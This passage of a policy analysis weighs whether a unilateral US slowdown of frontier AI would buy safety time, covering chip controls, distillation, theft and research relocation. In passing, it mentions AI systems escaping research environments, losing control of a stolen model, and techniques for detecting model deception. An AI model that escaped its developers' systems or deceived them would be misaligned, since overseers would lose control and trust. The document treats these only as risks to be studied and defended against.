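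If the rival keeps its normal pace, using up the whole lead delays the frontier by the length of that lead. A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but does not increase the delay. A government with an eight-month lead that wanted to finish three months ahead could therefore delay the frontier by only five months.

The leader can gain more time than its lead only if the rival moves more slowly than normal. Recent evidence suggests the opposite. The midpoint of the UK institute's range fell from eight months to five and a half in roughly a year, so Chinese open-weight developers gained about 0.2 months every month. Taken literally, that rate matches the last row of the table. A Chinese pace of 0.8 would depart from the recent trend, and American policy would have to cause it.

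### Chips

Computing power is the main American advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a House committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital held Chinese developers back. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

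In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times China's computing power, and that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes the American developer's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in computing power because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. The two numbers fit a square-root rule (√3.5 ≈ 1.9).

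Parrack concludes that an American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29 percent of its chips under the square-root rule, and use the rest for safety and security. It could also regain a lead it had given up. This is a strong argument against the fear that a lost lead cannot be regained, but it depends on Chinese developers continuing to work separately. If four Chinese companies of equal size pooled their chips, they would have slightly more than the American developer.

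The controls have also let some chips through. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained more advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued guidance that sales to such subsidiaries require a licence. The White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

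thezvi notes that Amodei supports three bills that would tighten export controls. The MATCH Act concerns the machines China needs to make its own chips, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location. All three will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some people expect advantages like this to make up for its weaker chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

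### Rented computing power

The American rule of November 2026 concerns chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. It adds up computing power across linked data centres and covers access through intermediaries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chinese companies therefore cannot use either arrangement to avoid the licence requirement. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

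Early reports suggest that the rule could slow some developers considerably. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its competitor Zhipu (also called Z.AI) missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and may not release it until 2027. These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and developers often miss their own deadlines.

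If each Moonshot release brought the same improvement as before, doubling the time between releases would halve the company's pace. But how quickly China catches up depends on its fastest developer. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

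A rough calculation for China as a whole assumes that rented chips supply about a fifth of its AI computing power, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate for the November rule. If China lost all of them and research speed followed the square-root rule, its developers would move at √0.8, or about 89 percent, of their former pace. With an eight-month lead and the United States at half speed, the delay would grow from eight months to about ten. Perfect enforcement of this rule would therefore help only modestly.

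Enforcement may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over that service. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law. A data-centre operator could argue that BIS had asked Congress for an authority it now claims to have already.

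The rule could also make future restrictions less effective. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Chan told VOA that he expects the American lead to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable over time. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether systems built on Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. A slowdown that relies on chip controls is therefore more likely to work in the next year or two than later.

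### Theft

If a Chinese intelligence service stole the weights of the best American model, the lead would fall to almost nothing in a day. Parrack thinks the United States could also lose its lead if its research methods were stolen. He cites a 2024 RAND study to support his view that frontier developers are not on track to withstand an attack by a state and would probably need help.

That study predates Anthropic's move to isolated training computers and its repair of more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. But the only public account of that work comes from Anthropic, which said in February that no company could defend against foreign intelligence services on its own.

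A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model. Parrack estimates that the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China even if the two countries' models were equally capable, which would matter for the economy and for defence. That advantage would not help, however, if the danger was that a Chinese developer would lose control of the stolen model.

Slowing down can protect the lead if developers use the time to improve security. Suppose a six-week delay shortens an eight-month lead by the full 1.4 months. The delay breaks even in expected lead if it reduces the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by about 17 percentage points, because 0.17 × 8 is about 1.4. Delaying only pretraining slows research by much less than six weeks, so the real break-even point is lower.

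### A rival that learns from the leader

Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat if American ones did. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They distill American models and buy data and practice environments that have become cheaper since American companies first used them. They also avoid research that American developers have already shown to be unproductive or expensive.

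Based on computing power alone, the Institute for Progress expected an American lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, it estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about half, to roughly what Epoch AI measured. ChinaTalk thinks the other channels make the true benefit to Chinese labs somewhat larger. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

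This dependence changes the arithmetic. Let *d* be the share of the rival's progress that comes from the leader's newest work. When the leader slows to *s*, the rival slows to

*f* = 1 − *d*(1 − *s*),

and the delay becomes *L* / (1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.4, a leader at half speed slows its rival to 0.8, and an eight-month lead gives a delay of about 13 months. The estimate that distillation wins back half the lead is not a measurement of *d*, because it concerns how far behind China is and not how fast it moves.

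The formula also makes the effect look too immediate. A developer seven months behind can keep learning from existing American models while it closes much of the gap, and loses that help only as it nears the front. Its dependence on American work therefore protects the United States more from being left far behind than from being caught. thezvi similarly thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially on the question of whether China would push the frontier much further.

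To stop distillation, American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting data. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data taken by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, but Reuters' sources in China also said the safeguards had slowed Zhipu and Moonshot.

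The safeguards are weakest in programming. A developer that uses Claude to write code can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, even when its reasoning is hidden, and then train another model on those actions. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese developers have copied most and are closest to the American frontier. It is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Less protected models are also worth copying. Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models, according to one of Reuters' sources, so protecting the American lead depends on the least protected of the strong models.

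How much of its lead the United States would lose also depends on how it slows down. If developers kept new models from the public for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have fewer recent models to copy, and ChinaTalk expects that this would preserve the real lead or even widen it. But like any rule on releases, this would hardly slow research inside the companies. A compute cap or waiting period would slow that research, but it would also reduce the lead more.

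### How much time safety work needs

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work. But in a passage quoted by Qian, he writes that if democratic countries slow down without China by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

If China keeps its normal pace, a national slowdown gives the low end of the one- to two-year delay he wants only if the lead is 12 months, the longest he estimates. If China slows to 0.8 of its normal pace while the United States runs at half speed, a 6-month lead gives a 10-month delay and a 12-month lead gives a 20-month delay. These delays are much closer to what he wants. His case for a unilateral slowdown depends heavily on his case for export controls.

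Lifland wants many years, and no combination of leads and controls in the estimates above provides that much time. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI models help with the work.

Amodei and Lifland are partly answering different questions. If a year of work cut the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 8 percent, Amodei could fairly call that a large reduction in risk, while Lifland could fairly object that 8 percent is still unacceptable. But they also disagree about how hard alignment is, and neither has published an estimate of how long each unsolved problem will take to solve.

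Safety researchers can also accomplish more than the length of the delay suggests. If a developer with an eight-month lead slows to half speed, they have 16 months to work before rivals catch up, and the developer can move staff and chips to them during that time. Adding people does not always produce results sooner, and some problems may appear only in more capable models, which a slowdown postpones. Still, a developer that doubles its safety staff should get more from an eight-month delay than one that only waits.

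A lead of several months looks long enough to fix known faults. OpenAI found and fixed several routes out of its research systems during an 11-day pause, though outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs were enough. Several months is probably too short to develop a method that reliably controls systems more capable than people, and nobody can say how long would be enough. A national slowdown is therefore easier to justify as a way to repair present systems and strengthen security than as a complete solution.

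When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". A government that takes this view will keep waiting for a bigger lead instead of slowing down. Congress could avoid this by setting a limit in advance, for example by slowing developers until the measured lead falls to three months.

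### Measurements for 2027

A rule of that kind needs a better measure of the lead than any in use now. Embedded evaluators could record when an American model first passes a fixed set of tests inside the company, and CAISI could give the same tests to Chinese models on the day they come out. That would remove the distortion caused by American companies' release schedules. The result would still be an upper estimate of the lead, because it would not count unreleased Chinese models.

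It should become clearer after the February licensing deadline whether chip controls slow China. If the United States continued at full speed and Chinese developers fell to 80 percent of that pace, their lag would grow by about 2.4 months in a year. A few months of data would not be enough to show this growth, since releases alone can move the lag by a month or more. Chan suggests watching the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips, which would show how much effect the controls could still have.

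Anthropic's four-month delay in giving broad access to Mythos offers a natural experiment on whether Chinese developers learn from leading American models. Researchers could compare Chinese progress on finding software flaws before, during and after the delay with progress on skills where other American models were available throughout. If Chinese progress slowed only on finding software flaws, that would be evidence of such learning. Other American models also improved during those months, so the comparison might miss a small effect.

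The dispute over safety time is harder to measure, but developers could test whether their methods last by taking the techniques that detect deception in one model and applying them unchanged to the next two generations. If the techniques kept working with small repairs, Amodei's figure of a year or two would look more plausible. If each generation needed new techniques, safety researchers would never get ahead of the models, and Lifland's figure of many years would be the better guide.

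## Whether restricted research moves abroad

A national slowdown could fail even if no rival country were racing. If an American developer moved its restricted research to Abu Dhabi or Singapore, the slowdown might delay a dangerous model only a little, and American officials would know less about it. The risk depends on how hard the research is to move and how far American law applies to it abroad.

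### What would have to move

Ideas and model weights are the easiest parts of AI research to move abroad. Anyone can read published methods, and staff remember many of the unpublished ones. The weights of the largest open models take up roughly a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. The Biden administration wrote an export control for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A developer facing a pause on training could therefore copy a finished model to a foreign subsidiary and continue post-training there, unless the pause also covered the subsidiary.

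Money can move abroad almost as easily. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. American investors could also keep funding research in most countries, though not in China. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred them from funding Chinese companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Staff are harder to move because they have families, visas and other job offers. Still, some could transfer to London, where Google DeepMind is based and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices. Barnett warns that governments could not enforce a research ban through interviews if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. But so few people can advance the frontier that others would probably notice if many of them left at once.

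Chips and electricity are the main obstacles to moving research abroad. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) expects computing capacity to go where power is cheap, infrastructure is easy to build and governments offer incentives. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* argues from a model of data-centre returns that how quickly a site can open matters more than energy prices or taxes, because a site earns nothing during the years it may wait for a grid connection. If so, a developer that wanted to leave would choose among the few countries that can provide a large site quickly.

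### Where the computing power is

Estimates of how computing power is spread differ because some count where chips are and others count who owns them.

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI computing power added since 2022 | To mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Location of AI chip clusters, by performance | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership of leading AI chips | End of 2025 | 71%, held by five companies | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |

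All three figures come from Epoch AI. The first appears in its *Geopolitics of AI* and leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports the same data, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips were less powerful on average.

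China's total supply of AI chips is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips through 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the whole Chinese supply, including chips in other countries that companies use remotely, at about 2.8 million, but claims to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

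American developers have begun to build data centres abroad for reasons unrelated to safety rules. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and in July OpenAI announced a smaller site in Norway. In October Google said it would spend about $15 billion on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, India, and in November xAI announced a site of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. Announced capacity often arrives late or not at all, but these projects give the companies partners, land and government contacts that would help them move research abroad faster.

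A data center's location also does not show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of the largest systems remotely through cloud services. A developer could therefore rent chips abroad and have its staff run the experiments from California, unless the law also covered remote use.

### Stem cells after 2001

The best-documented national restriction on research began on 9 August 2001, when President George W. Bush announced that federal money could not fund work on human embryonic stem cells taken from embryos after that date. States, charities and companies could still fund it. The limit lasted until March 2009, and many scientists feared that the United States would fall behind.

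In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) compared 1,847 papers on these cells with papers in two fields the policy did not cover, other stem-cell research and RNA interference (a way of silencing genes). The table gives each group's share of the papers published between about 1999 and 2010.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
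|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with strict rules or norms | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share of research on human embryonic stem cells held up, partly because states replaced some of the missing federal money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey began funding the work in 2005 and 2006. Publications soon rose in those states and fell in states that offered nothing. American scientists also worked with colleagues abroad, who co-wrote nearly 30 percent of their papers on these cells. They collaborated with scientists in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with scientists in countries with strict ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5.

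Bush's policy mainly affected derivation, the creation of new cell lines from embryos, and that work did move abroad. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share of derivation papers fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to about 14 percent in 2002–2005, while China, South Korea and Britain gained. Over the same period, the American share of all papers on human embryonic stem cells rose. The numbers are small, since the percentages match two papers out of eight and five out of 36. The American share of derivation papers for 1998–2008 as a whole was 24 percent, so it must have recovered after 2005.

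Researchers disagreed for years about whether the policy had hurt American science. Some had inferred a decline from publication counts, but Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, saw none. Moon and Cho report that Löser's group suggested differing definitions might explain the dispute. The United States seems to lag if the count includes every paper that cites the 1998 discovery of the cells, but not if it includes only papers that made or used the cells.

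Paper counts don't measure how many scientists emigrated. The best-known case, Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, announced his move to Cambridge in July 2001, before Bush had decided. But foreign governments saw an opportunity. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance had made it strategic to enter the field.

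Bush limited only federal funding, so other funders could fill the gap at home. A federal pause on AI research would also bind companies that spend their own money, and state funding could not get around it. The ten strict countries are therefore a closer comparison, and their share of embryonic stem cell research was well under half their share of neighbouring fields. Public opinion in those countries might have discouraged the work even without a law. An embryo laboratory is also far cheaper to set up than a frontier data centre, so AI research should be slower to move abroad.

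### Edited embryos

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. It needs only a fertility clinic and a few specialists. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Since March 2021, Chinese law has made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself, with up to seven years in prison.

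Some researchers have crossed borders to avoid such rules. Since late 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would create a genetically modified baby. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang reported the birth of a boy from an egg that combined the mother's nuclear DNA with a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. His team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. The FDA told him in 2017 to stop marketing the technique. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up, had considered editing embryos in the United Arab Emirates.

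These cases are few, considering how little equipment the work needs. One likely reason is that researchers have few places to go. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. A European convention binds some of them, but most wrote their laws separately. Parallel national laws can therefore prevent most moves abroad without a worldwide treaty. This precedent is less reassuring for a country that restricts AI alone, because other governments are competing to host data centres and the profits are far larger.

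### Market access

A government can set conditions on selling to its citizens. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is, and a developer outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it. The Act's preamble says such a developer should follow European copyright rules regardless of where it trained the model. Congress could do the same for safety by barring from the American market any model whose training broke American limits, even if it was trained in Norway.

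Developers can avoid a rule on sales by staying out of the market it covers. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Leaving the United States market would be harder, because American customers provide much of the industry's income. But a rule on sales does not cover a company that trains a dangerous model abroad and uses it only internally. Enforcing the rule also requires knowing how a foreign model was developed, which sellers have a reason to conceal.

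### Export licences for chips

Companies that export American chips, or pass them on abroad, need a licence for some destinations and customers. The requirement can apply even when a buyer operates outside its home country, and it has covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

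Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. But buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The present rules would therefore make it easier for an American developer to move its research to Malaysia than for a Malaysian company to start its own. Exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, except in deals that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

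Licences can carry conditions. Under rules published in January (Federal Register, 2026), Chinese buyers of certain chips must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and exporters may send China no more than half as much of a product as they ship to American customers. Similar conditions could discourage developers from moving research abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only developers that submit to oversight should be able to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, and that countries without certified regulation should not be able to import them. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

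Smuggling is the usual means of evasion. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Enforcement also takes time. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A large American developer would find smuggling much harder to hide, because frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips in regular use.

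### Rules on cloud access

The American rule on rented chips was meant to close a large loophole. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, far more than the rule now allows without a licence.

Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves companies based in any of 22 countries, and the data centre's operator must get a licence if its customers change. The licence requirement therefore covers chips already abroad, according to The National Law Review. It also applies when an operator trains a model for a company from one of these countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

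A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would be enough for experiments but not for one large training run. It could also hide behind a shell company or misuse the exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see. Operators must report their use of that exception, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

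None of this restrains an American developer abroad, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. Congress could write a similar rule for American customers doing restricted research. Five American companies own 71 percent of the leading AI chips, so a duty on those companies would cover most of the computing power a developer could rent worldwide.

### Duties that follow people and companies

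Some American laws bind citizens and companies wherever they are. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents, to get a licence before helping China make advanced chips. Within days, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. A pause could apply to US persons in the same way, so that an American who moved to Singapore to do restricted research would still be breaking the law.

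Employers can replace Americans with other nationals, and many researchers at American developers are foreign citizens who would no longer be bound after leaving the country. A parent company could also sell its foreign laboratory to local owners. Congress would have to state clearly that the law applies abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only inside the country. Host governments may also object. Since 1996, for example, the European Union has forbidden its companies to obey certain American sanctions on trade with Cuba.

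China also tries to regulate companies after they move abroad. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology.

### How strongly each option pushes research out

Embedded evaluators barely slow a developer's work, so they give it little reason to move abroad. A contract can also give them access to every site, so they could follow a team to London more easily than a government inspector could. But an evaluator needs a visa, and an employee who reports a danger in Abu Dhabi may have no whistleblower protection like California's. A company that moved to escape scrutiny could also let the contract lapse.

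An agency can demand records from an American parent company about its foreign laboratories, but it needs the host government's consent to inspect a data centre in another country. Companies have more reason to relocate the more the agency's rules hold up their research. Under the earlier calculation, a 60-day wait delays research by 30 days for each model that would double the speed of research, and few companies would rebuild abroad to save a month. Refusing to let a company train at all would give it a much stronger reason to move, especially if it expected the agency to refuse again.

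A compute cap is closer to a halt. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips at home may use only 5,000 of them for research, but can rent 20,000 abroad. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, research would go twice as fast abroad as under the cap, even though the foreign site has a fifth as many chips as the home one. Under a complete halt, even a small foreign site is better than none.

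Whether research moves abroad depends as much on how long the restriction lasts as on how strict it is. If it takes 18 months to build a comparable site abroad, a six-month pause would end before the site was ready, while a three-year pause would leave 18 months to do research there. A pause with no end date is the most likely to drive companies out, so it most needs rules that apply to American owners, staff and chips abroad. Those rules should take effect on the same day as the pause, because developers could otherwise sign foreign leases while Congress debated the rules.

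### Early signs of relocation

State limits on data-centre construction, such as New York's moratorium, offer the first test. Researchers could track every project these limits stop to see whether its owner builds in another state, builds abroad or gives up. Even if most projects moved to Ohio and almost none to Malaysia, a federal limit would need a separate test, because it would rule out Ohio too.

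The Commerce Department will soon have better data on relocation. Exporters must now report sales of advanced chips to American-owned buyers in the five listed countries, so officials can establish a baseline before Congress sets any limits. If American developers placed 10 percent of their new computing power abroad in the year before a cap and 12 percent in the year after, relocation would be small. If the share rose to 40 percent, the cap would be moving research abroad rather than slowing it, unless the foreign chips were used only to serve customers. Embedded evaluators could check how the chips were used.

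Researchers' job moves would be an earlier sign that work is going abroad, because people can move before a new data centre is ready. A few resignations would mean little, as frontier developers constantly hire from each other. But if a whole pretraining team joined a new company in Abu Dhabi within months of a pause, that would be strong evidence that the pause had failed to restrain them.
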